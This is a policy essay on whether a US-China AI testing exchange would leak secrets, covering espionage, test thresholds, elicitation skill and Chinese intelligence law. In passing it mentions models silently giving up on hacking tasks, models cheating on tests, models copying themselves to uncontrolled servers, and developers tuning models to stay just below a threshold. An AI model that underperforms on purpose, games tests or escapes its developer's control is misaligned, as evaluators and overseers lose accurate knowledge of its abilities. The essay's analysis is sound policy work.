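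AI has also made it easier to approach people without meeting them. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group in Washington, argues that AI agents can now help with every phase of recruitment. They can sort through large amounts of data to find promising targets, build psychological profiles from what people post online, and keep up hundreds of friendly conversations at once. The paper describes what the technology makes possible and does not document Chinese operations. If it is right, workshops add less and less to what a recruiter can do remotely, even for assessing people and staying in touch.

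There is some evidence of online approaches to government staff more generally. In March 2025 Reuters reported that a network of companies linked to a Chinese technology firm had advertised jobs to recently dismissed US government employees. Max Lesser, the analyst who uncovered the network, thought it resembled earlier intelligence operations. Reuters could not establish whether the network had ties to the Chinese government or had recruited anyone. None of these examples involves an AI evaluator.

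A second reply is that the United States has gained far more talent from open contact with China than it has lost, and that the balance still appears very favorable. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey, despite a new Chinese visa for scientists and large research grants. Thousand Talents had a similar weakness. Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* describes a study that found the youth branch attracted strong Chinese scientists back from abroad but very few non-Chinese scientists.

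Most Chinese researchers who came to the United States have also stayed. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization in Washington, looked at 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still worked at American universities or companies.

The recent trend is much less favorable to the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Carnegie's China center's finding that 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. Peking and Tsinghua universities now employ the most such researchers, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). The shift is partly because more AI researchers are returning to China, as *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes,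 and partly because more Chinese researchers never leave. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) summarizes a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China now produces researchers who work on the most advanced models and have never trained, worked or published abroad.

These figures weaken the idea that China needs a workshop to find capable AI researchers, but they do little to address the fear of espionage. A country with plenty of good engineers may still want to recruit one person who knows how an unreleased American model performed in a government test.

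### The China Initiative and its costs

From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran a broad campaign against this kind of risk, the China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors had already indicted Xu in April 2018, so they brought their most important case against a Chinese intelligence officer without it.

The campaign covered a wide range of conduct. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Department of Justice China-Related Cases for Economic Espionage & Criminal Behavior* (2020), which lists cases since January 2018, includes trade secret theft, visa fraud and wire fraud. For *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) built a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants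 had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, and some cases were still open. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

Several prosecutions of academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after his first trial ended without a verdict. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. Both cases were about what the scientists had disclosed on official forms, and neither man was charged with spying.

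*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure the effect on other scientists by surveying 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. People with strong feelings about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true percentages may be lower.

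Publication records also show that more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22% more than in the previous year. Researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT compiled the data. The pandemic and China's spending on science must account for some of the rise. Still, that year's total is far larger than the loss Strider found at Los Alamos, where 162 people left in 34 years, although the Los Alamos scientists may have known more that mattered to China's weapons programs.

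Because Xu generally approached people with connections to China, officials planning an AI exchange could easily repeat the mistake on a small scale by keeping Chinese-born testers out of the American delegation. That would give the MSS fewer of its usual targets, but it would also remove some of the people best able to follow what the Chinese specialists were saying to one another. The excluded testers would also feel undervalued, a feeling Burkett advises recruiters to look for.

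## Revealing which threats the United States worries about

American testers can reveal which threats their government worries about just by describing their work, even if nobody ever tries to recruit them. Tests take money and expert time, so governments mostly build them for dangers they take seriously.

### What a listener can infer from tests

Suppose a delegation from CAISI explains that CAISI has 300 hacking tasks, which staff replace every few months, and 40 biology questions, which have not changed in two years. A Chinese specialist would probably conclude that hacking is the higher priority. If two-thirds of the hacking tasks involve equipment that controls power stations, the specialist also learns which attacks the Americans fear most. If the delegation mentions that CAISI alerts the White House when a model solves more than 60% of the tasks, the specialist learns how much ability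 Washington will tolerate. If the Americans decline to discuss one type of equipment, that may be informative too.

These inferences can easily be wrong. A short biology test might mean that the Americans aren't very worried, that they couldn't hire enough biologists, or that they have a second test they don't mention.

CAISI's public reports raise similar questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from a Chinese company, describes a private set of 30 requests for help with hacking and lists their subjects, which include sabotage and evading common defenses. It gives no subjects for its private biology questions. It also describes no test on chemical weapons, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) names these as a focus of CAISI's testing agreements with American developers. A foreign reader can't tell whether CAISI skipped chemical weapons or tested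 for them without disclosing it, but could ask at a meeting.

### Georgy Flyorov and the missing physics papers

The best-known case of learning from an omission dates from 1942. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, so he knew what the journals should have contained. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

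The gap was conspicuous because physicists normally published freely. According to Physics Today (1976), even scientists who felt responsible for the consequences of their discoveries traditionally abhorred secrecy. The American magazine Time also reported the change during the war, announcing voluntary censorship of scientific publications and noting that *The Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, had cut back from two issues a month to one because so little non-secret research was left.

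The story is weaker as an example of harm because it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter added. Soviet agents had already sent reports on British atomic research to Moscow in autumn 1941.

A refusal to answer is informative when the Americans refuse more often on methods of attack that worry them than on other methods. Suppose a Chinese specialist thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain method worries them. If the Americans decline 90% of questions about methods that worry them and 10% of questions about other methods, one refusal raises that estimate to 90%. If they decline every question about methods of attack, a refusal leaves the estimate at 50%. Security rules for a meeting therefore need to cover whole subjects.

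CAISI's reports from July 2026 contain a small example. The GLM-5.2 report, dated 8 July, names the American models used for comparison. The best of them on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with 57%. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), this assessment did not name the top American models, which averaged 76%. Anyone who compares the two documents can infer that the unnamed models are probably well ahead of Mythos Preview. The test conditions may have changed a little, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24%, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

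### Restricted knowledge in questions and thresholds

Test questions about biological and nuclear weapons may be secret. Making such a weapon takes many steps, some of which are in textbooks. A model that helps with an easy step adds little danger, so a good test focuses on the steps where people usually fail. Anyone who reads the test and its marking scheme gets an expert list of those obstacles, perhaps with solutions.

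Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has worked with the national laboratories to test whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society reports that this testing takes place in a Top Secret environment. The agency and Anthropic have also developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are receiving the methodology through an industry group. The government is evidently willing to share some methods while keeping the test questions secret.

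China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so a list of the basic obstacles to building them would hardly help it. The list would do more harm if the questions drew on advanced American designs, or if China passed it to a country without a bomb. The risk in biology is harder to judge because outsiders know less about what Chinese weapons specialists already understand.

Disclosing a threshold raises a different problem. A threshold is the test result at which a government or company acts, for example by delaying a model's release. Suppose the US government acts when a model can complete 20 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. A foreign intelligence service that learned this could plan to use a model capable of 19 steps, which would probably go on sale without special restrictions. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could make its model stop at 19. The foreign service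 could also get some idea of how much American officials trust their own defenses.

### The classified evaluations begun in June 2026

Trump ordered a classified testing process on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a way of measuring how well AI models can hack: the Treasury; the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cyber defense agency. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, has the central role because its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order makes the head of CAISI's parent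 agency a consultant to the process but does not mention CAISI.

According to Asia Society, officials classified the benchmark partly because a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about American offensive and defensive cyber operations. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a detailed test could show attackers how to improve their own systems. The article also notes that classification prevents customers and researchers from checking whether the government applies its rules consistently.

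The White House finished the accompanying framework for developers in early August but did not publish it. People briefed on its contents told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models, whose weights are private, and that reviewers would store these models in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents the sharing of models with foreign governments.

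The planned exchange is delicate because it overlaps with classified work. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also heads one of the three departments responsible for the classified benchmark. He offered to talk to China about testing models before release, which is also the purpose of the classified process. Americans who know the secret threshold would have to discuss testing without hinting at what it is. People without access to the classified work couldn't reveal it, but they also couldn't say much about how the government now judges the strongest models.

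Outsiders can learn a little about the threshold from the government's actions. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. A foreign analyst could make only a poor guess at the threshold by comparing these decisions with public test scores, because the Fable decision reportedly reflected a fear that users could get around the model's safeguards, which is separate from how well it hacks.

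### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI also assesses Chinese models. Its September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST, its parent agency. In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

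The two reports from July 2026 focused more on danger. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as an American model released in February, and it refused none of 10 tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts.

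Both reports came out after administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the June order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), so the pause apparently either didn't apply to Chinese models or didn't last. In August, Representative Ro Khanna was still complaining about unpublished results in a letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026).

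This second role makes CAISI an awkward partner for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". If a Chinese specialist candidly explained where a model's safeguards fail, the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to chips, might publish the weakness in CAISI's next report.

Chinese visitors would have good reason to ask how CAISI tests Chinese models, but some of those tests work only while developers haven't seen them. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. If DeepSeek obtained the PortBench tasks and trained on them, CAISI would lose one of its checks on the company's claims.

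Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to serious talks about evaluation, so leaving it out would weaken them. CAISI could instead send people who work only on American models, if it has enough staff to divide the work that way. They would know less about how the United States assesses China, but more about unreleased American models.

### What is already public

Supporters of an exchange can reply that China hardly needs a meeting to learn which threats worry US officials. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a threshold at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. According to Asia Society, China's own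 AI safety framework covers the first three and includes a system for grading risks.

Chinese readers also follow the American debate closely. In September 2026, the journal Wenhua Zongheng published a translation of a Center for a New American Security report on the dangers of Chinese AI. The Center is a Washington research organization. The journal advised readers to read the report critically, to understand how Americans think about the subject.

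Allied institutes publish a surprising amount of technical detail. The British and American account of the simulated attack gives the size of the network (about 20 machines) and the time a human expert would need (roughly 20 hours). It also lists what the test leaves out, such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms.

Telling China about a danger can also be useful. If Washington wants Chinese developers to stop their models from helping terrorists make a pathogen, it has to say so, and probably has to explain how serious the problem is. The dialogue is therefore partly meant to disclose some US priorities.

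The reply is strong for broad categories but much weaker for details. Many published company thresholds are descriptions, such as "meaningfully help a novice", and evaluators still have to decide which score counts as meaningful. The EU's AI Act does set a numerical threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but that measures the size of the training run, not which danger matters most. The NSA's threshold remains secret, along with the most sensitive test questions and the results for many unreleased models. Governments also rarely publish how they divide staff and money between dangers, or which dangers they have decided to ignore. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warned publicly in November that ordinary evaluations may miss security differences in Chinese models, but put other material in a classified annex.

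### An easy case and a hard one

If an American opened a session by saying that the United States worries about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, this would do practically no additional harm, because Trump's order already states that concern and CAISI publishes hacking scores for Chinese models. The objection would therefore fail, and it would still fail if the American named ExploitBench, which anyone can look up. It would begin to have some force if the American said which power grid or bank the government thought most vulnerable.

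Suppose the American presents a biology test that covers four ways of making a dangerous agent, and a Chinese specialist who knows of a fifth asks why the test omits it. American experts might have tried the fifth pathway and found that it doesn't work, and saying so could save a weapons program years of wasted effort. The pathway might work so well that the government tests it only in classified facilities. Or the staff may have run out of time, in which case the specialist would learn that models may be going on sale without anyone having checked this danger.

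Refusing to answer wouldn't fully protect the secret either, if the American had willingly explained the other four choices. China probably couldn't get the answer from any published source, and stealing it would take time and carry some risk of discovery. The objection is right in this case, and it justifies keeping the contents of biological tests off the agenda altogether. Chinese participants would notice the gap, but they could infer much less from it than Flyorov did from the journals, because the United States has never published such material freely and all the participants would expect it to be secret.

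## Passing on skill in drawing out a model's abilities

American evaluators could explain how they get high scores out of a model without showing anyone a test question. Critics worry that Chinese laboratories would use such explanations to build stronger models. Much of this skill is already public, so the strength of the objection depends on the part that isn't.

### How evaluators raise a score

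Capability elicitation is the search for the conditions in which a finished model performs best. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to plan, or give it tools such as a command line. They can collect several answers and pick the best, or build a scaffold, a program that leads the model through rounds of work and correction. Many recent models also do better if they can reason for longer before answering. Some evaluators train the model further on similar tasks, which is the only one of these techniques that changes its weights.

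The institute cites research that found improvements comparable to those from training with five to 20 times as much computing power. A country that has trouble buying advanced chips has an obvious reason to want that skill.

A simple test can badly mislead if it gives a model only one attempt at a task. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An evaluator who allowed one attempt would probably record a failure, even though a criminal who tried 50 times would probably succeed.

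That formula is too optimistic for many real tests. A model that lacks a necessary fact will fail however often it tries. Repetition also helps less when nobody can tell which answer is right. It helps a hacker, who knows when a break-in has worked, more than a patient who gets 50 different diagnoses and doesn't know which one to believe.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes matter. Working mainly at the British institute, they ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public tests, allowing them many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than usual.

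| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
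| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Letting the models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five tests, by a factor of 1.11 on FrontierMath and 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam, counting a question as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

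McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general techniques, so their figures are closer to a minimum than to the best a determined team could achieve. Most of what they added was computing time, which a Chinese laboratory can't get from a conversation.

### Tests as training material

Elicitation techniques, which keep tests from understating a model's abilities, can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues note that the standing instructions of some reasoning models now include thinking step by step. They therefore describe sharing elicitation techniques as potentially "particularly sensitive".

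Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate: verifying claims about AI systems, safety protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluation. For each, they ask whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. They find the least risk in verification and protocols. They consider evaluation riskier, partly because of elicitation, but they don't conclude that rivals should avoid cooperating on it, and they see less risk in shared testing software.

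A developer can strengthen a model more directly by training it on the test itself, a danger that Karson Elmgren raised in the RAND commentary of January 2025. In one common kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful behavior more likely. An automatically scored test supplies both the tasks and the scoring program. Elicitation matters here too, because this kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

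A test can help a developer even if no model trains on it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that someone who wants a dangerous ability can use the scores to measure progress toward it. A developer could try several versions of a model and keep whichever scored highest.

These uses depend on having the actual tasks, which an exchange of practices wouldn't necessarily include. Evaluators already share practices separately from tasks. Defense One (2026) reports that a voluntary testing program at NIST gives developers common measures and scoring but tests their models on "blind" data, which is not meant for training. The program began with image analysis, so it is only a loose parallel. Even without the actual tasks, a talk on designing good ones could help a developer write thousands more, and advice on how to stop models from cheating would be as useful in training as in testing.

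Elmgren's other main example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Researchers pursue it largely to check that models are safe, but in a few cases their findings have inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, and they are especially useful to developers with fewer chips, including Chinese ones. Guest and Williams cite Hyena, a design that helps models handle longer texts and seems to have benefited from safety-motivated interpretability work. This is a good reason to keep interpretability off the agenda, but little reason to avoid discussing how to score tests.

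Elmgren also worries that successful safety work might encourage Chinese organizations to move faster, for instance by putting somewhat safer but still unreliable AI into military systems. He still favors engagement, citing American help to the Soviet Union with devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear launches. He prefers less technical subjects, such as the levels of danger at which governments should become more concerned.

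Guest and Williams would share methods for testing a model's evasive abilities, such as copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control, but would be much more cautious about offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon. A government could use offensive abilities against the United States, but it is harder to see how it could use a model that escapes everybody's control, including its own. They admit that the division is imperfect, because a technique that makes a model better at acting alone could help anyone build a more capable agent.

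### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Critics can argue that explaining a method in person passes on skill even when the method is already published, because experts know things they don't write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this tacit knowledge by following the spread of a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defense laboratory first operated one in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and then announced it. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974).

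None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from it. Of the 12 knowledge transfers he mapped, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one detail missing from the papers. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor. A scientist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but that made the wire to the upper electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a metal frame.

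Experts could also mislead people without meaning to. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American group's worked with lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

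The stronger country can also lack tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western scientists failed to repeat these measurements for about 20 years, partly because they lacked the Russian team's tacit knowledge.

Easily missed details can hide what an AI model is able to do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers at Transluce raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing software packages missing from the standard setup. The British institute found that it had underestimated some models' hacking ability because they were refusing to do the tasks, in some cases by giving up without saying so.

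Yet software is much easier to copy than a laser. If Transluce sends someone a version with the packages installed, that person gets the better score without knowing what was wrong. The knowledge that isn't copied with the code is mainly judgment, such as recognizing from a strange failure that the setup is broken. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and has a working group to develop the more intuitive side among its staff. It also says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a technique that helps an American model may not help a Chinese one.

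Collins's findings are also somewhat reassuring about a two-day workshop. Scientists who visited a working laser often went home, failed to build one, and had to visit or call again. A single presentation would probably pass on little tacit knowledge, but a series of working sessions at the same computer could pass on a lot.

Some laser scientists protected their secrets by answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, since a visitor often wouldn't know what to ask. This tactic would probably work less well with Chinese evaluators, who run similar tests themselves and would know which details mattered.

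### What Chinese laboratories can already read

Supporters of an exchange can point to a large and growing public literature. Anyone can also download Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, or Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment on Inspect and used its feature that summarizes earlier work when a model's context window fills up. In June 2026 the institute also began releasing parts of the engineering software behind its own evaluations.

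Evaluation methods are also public. CAISI asked for comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States but not China, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its section on capability elicitation recommends testing ideas on two to five questions, refining them on 70–80% of the remaining material, and keeping 20–30% for the final test. Otherwise evaluators may tune their method to the questions that produce the reported score, which the network's guide calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

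That guide is less helpful on the subjects that worry critics most. It covers fairly simple tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards and most of the special problems of testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, though it refers readers to other public documents on agents. Another public paper, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), describes how the British, Australian and EU bodies varied prompts and tools in hacking tests of two open models. Chinese specialists can read about this work, but they didn't get the experience of working alongside those bodies for months.

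Chinese evaluators have plenty of experience of their own. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed models for seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and deception. None of the models crossed the lab's "yellow line", or early warning level, for hacking. A February 2026 update added more complex hacking scenarios and examined agents that expand their own memory and tools. In Beijing, Tong, Zhao and colleagues built *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), another set of tests for severe risks. Three of the eight contributors to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a plan for managing the risks of open models, work for the Chinese developer Z.ai.

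These reports show that Chinese specialists know the main techniques, but they don't show how well the specialists use them. The Shanghai laboratory's reassuring 2025 result on hacking could mean that the models were weak, or that the testers failed to draw out their full abilities.

The skill may not be very scarce. Petrov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, invited outside teams to enter AI systems in two hacking competitions. The AI teams finished in the top 5% of one and the top 10% of the other, for a total of $7,500 in prize money. Models have also begun to do some of the work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models built scaffolds that substantially raised weaker models' scores, mostly on puzzles about what other people believe, though the benefit shrank as the weaker model improved. A Chinese laboratory with a strong model can probably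 use it to design scaffolds without advice from CAISI.

### What a Chinese developer would still lack

A developer that sells AI agents already works hard on prompts, tools and scaffolds, because customers pay for results. It can also learn directly from American models by training on their answers, which is called distillation. American companies probably know more than CAISI about using such skill to improve products, so an engineer changing employers would be a more serious loss than a government tester giving a talk.

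CAISI's most valuable knowledge comes from testing American models before release. If its estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading American models is typical, American testers have already studied models as capable as the ones Chinese companies will build next. They may know which tests will soon be too easy, how such models cheat on tests, and which promising techniques took a month to try and failed. Testers rarely describe failures in papers but can pass them on especially easily in conversation. The same information would help Chinese testers notice a dangerous ability before a company released a model's weights, after which nobody could recall them.

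The objection is strongest here. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also train models, so advice given to their evaluators could easily reach their training teams. An American who explained how to build a large supply of realistic hacking tasks could help those teams train the next model, even if every evaluator present cared only about safety.

Elmgren is right that a lead of a few months could matter, but a meeting would affect only a small part of it. If a session saved a Chinese laboratory two weeks of experiments with scaffolds, its next model would probably not arrive two weeks sooner, because the laboratory would still need the same chips, data and training time. The saving would matter more if work on scaffolds was delaying the laboratory, or if the advice improved how it trained every later model.

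Elmgren's argument therefore justifies excluding unpublished findings about unreleased models, and hands-on work on hacking or biological tasks, from the meetings. It is a much weaker argument against discussing how to report results. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of computing budgets instead of a single figure, so that readers can see whether a model was still improving when the test stopped. The two governments could adopt that practice without either explaining how it got its best score.

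## Whether Chinese participants act for the state

Chinese evaluators might pass American advice to people outside their own laboratories. Critics put this more strongly: Chinese participants act for the state, so telling them something amounts to telling the MSS. That charge combines four claims, which need different evidence:

- Chinese participants are state employees.
- The state can compel them to report what they hear.
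- Officials brief them before a meeting and debrief them afterwards.
- Some of them are intelligence officers.

Suppose a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory spends two days in Shenzhen comparing scoring methods with testers from CAISI. A state-backed institute pays her salary, but the MSS learns nothing from that alone. If an officer can demand her notes, the MSS can learn what the Americans said, but only if it thinks to ask. If her employer routinely interviews staff after meetings with foreigners, it probably has a record of the conversation whether or not the MSS is interested. Sending an intelligence officer in her place would be worse, because the officer could steer the conversation.

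### State employment

Most of the likely Chinese participants work for the state or for institutions that depend on it, such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues write that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals.

CnAISDA is not formally part of the government. But in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan reports being told that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that also coordinates AI policy between ministries. If that is right, CnAISDA is closer to the government than its description as an association suggests.

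None of this is evidence of spying. CAISI's staff also work for their government, and a public salary mainly shows that a government can set someone's priorities.

### What Chinese law can compel

The usual evidence that the state can compel Chinese participants to help it is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 16 lets officers with the required documents question people and examine files. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

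Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argues that these articles shifted citizens' duties from defense to offense. The 2014 counterespionage law had mainly obliged people to help stop spying against China, whereas the new law obliged them to help China gather intelligence. The new law doesn't define intelligence work, and its second article connects it to almost any national interest, including economic development. Tanner also found no stated right to refuse and no distinction between obstructing an officer and failing to help.

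Jeremy Daum, writing for the website China Law Translate in 2024, doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the penalties apply only to obstruction. The help must also be lawful, so other statutes, such as China's law on personal data, could apply. Daum thinks the best clue to what "intelligence work" means is Article 11, which concerns conduct that endangers China's security and involves foreigners.

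If a CAISI tester told the researcher in Shenzhen how many attempts to allow a model, Daum's reading would probably not require her to tell the MSS, because the advice endangers nobody in China. Tanner's reading might require it, because better AI helps the economy. If the tester tried to recruit her, both readings would require her to report it.

The dispute matters less in practice than it seems. Daum accepts that a Chinese citizen would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services, whatever the statute means, and his article's title ends "And Why it Doesn't Matter". The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the law as partly codifying existing practice, so the MSS presumably didn't need the law to pressure a scientist. Even the US government is cautious about the legal point.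 Its National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American companies to assist intelligence efforts.

American planners should therefore assume that a Chinese participant can't refuse a request from the Ministry of State Security (MSS). But they shouldn't infer that the MSS has already made one, because that depends on the particular person and meeting.

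The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, gives participants another reason to talk to the authorities. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, it expanded the definition of espionage from covering state secrets and intelligence to covering any documents, data, materials or items related to national security, without defining that phrase. The law also forbids people to refuse to answer, or to answer untruthfully, when state security officers investigate suspected espionage. An evaluator who told Americans where a Chinese model's safeguards fail could reasonably worry that they had broken this law, and reporting the whole conversation before being asked might be the safest course.

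### Briefing and debriefing

The evidence on briefing is more specific. In April 2021 the MSS issued rules on protecting Chinese organizations from foreign spies. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021* (2021) gives the text in English. State security agencies draw up a list of key organizations, taking account of their industry, secrets and dealings with foreigners. A listed organization must train staff before they travel abroad, supervise them while they are away and interview them when they return. It must also take precautions in "foreign exchanges and cooperation", which would cover a meeting in Shenzhen.

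Under a separate article, state security agencies are to work with the science authorities to strengthen the same training and interviews for researchers at research institutions generally. Listed organizations have a firmer duty, which Mai describes as a requirement in *China opens new front in national fight against spy threats*.

These interviews are meant to catch foreign spies. But an interviewer who asks whether an American seemed too curious will also learn what the American was curious about, and that information could easily reach people who collect intelligence.

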